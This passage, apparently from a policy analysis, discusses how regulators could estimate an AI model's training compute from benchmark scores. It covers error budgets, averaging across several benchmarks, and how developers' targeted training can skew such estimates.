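Developers can estimate their own compute much more precisely than an outsider can from benchmark scores. The guidelines call for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators ask for two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the number of parameters and tokens. The two can legitimately differ by a factor of two, but they would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That tenfold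 limit would be too strict for benchmark readings, because R1's uncorrected reading is about nine times its actual compute even on a curve that suits it unusually well.

A benchmark reading adds little when better evidence is available. Suppose a regulator can estimate compute to within a factor of 3 from energy use and to within a factor of 35 from a benchmark reading. Averaging the two, weighted by precision, gives the benchmark reading about 9% of the weight and narrows the interval only from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2.9.

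EU regulators can now ask for that better evidence. The AI Office, which enforces the rules, sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Using several domains

A checker can reduce some of the errors by combining several tests. Suppose each test has an error of its own, with standard deviation τ, as well as an error that it shares with all the others, with standard deviation ω. Averaging the estimates from m tests gives

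σ² = ω² + τ² / m

In the budget above, the errors from the questions and the slope are specific to each test. If the tests share the other errors, using five tests would narrow the factor from 35 to 27, and using an unlimited number would narrow it only to 25.

The true benefit of averaging may be larger, because a model's efficiency is partly specific to a domain. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability number predicted models' scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses photographs. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A compute estimate from either test alone would favour one company, and averaging cancels part of this bias. Epoch AI now combines 59 benchmarks in its capability index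 and reports scores for 264 models.

The formula assumes that the errors specific to each test are independent, but developers choose which domains to train, and a decision to run more RL on checkable problems raises maths, code and science scores together. An estimate averaged mostly over those tests will be too high, however many are included. Ho and colleagues also warn that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it generally. The gap is 186-fold on hard MATH problems and 41-fold on MMLU-Pro, as one would expect if some developers had concentrated on maths.

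A checker can make this harder by fixing the list of tests before seeing any scores and including some that developers have little reason to train for. Each test still needs its own G and slope, but few tests outside maths, science and general knowledge have a published slope.

Disagreement between tests may be more useful than their average. On curves that pass through V3, R1's uncorrected score implies 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining on GPQA Diamond and about 1.5 × 10²⁵ on MMLU-Pro. R1 scored lower than V3 on IFEval, the instruction-following test, so that estimate would be below 3.3 × 10²⁴. More pretraining would normally have raised all three scores. When the estimates differ this much, a checker has reason to suspect that post-training produced much of the highest one, even without seeing the base model.
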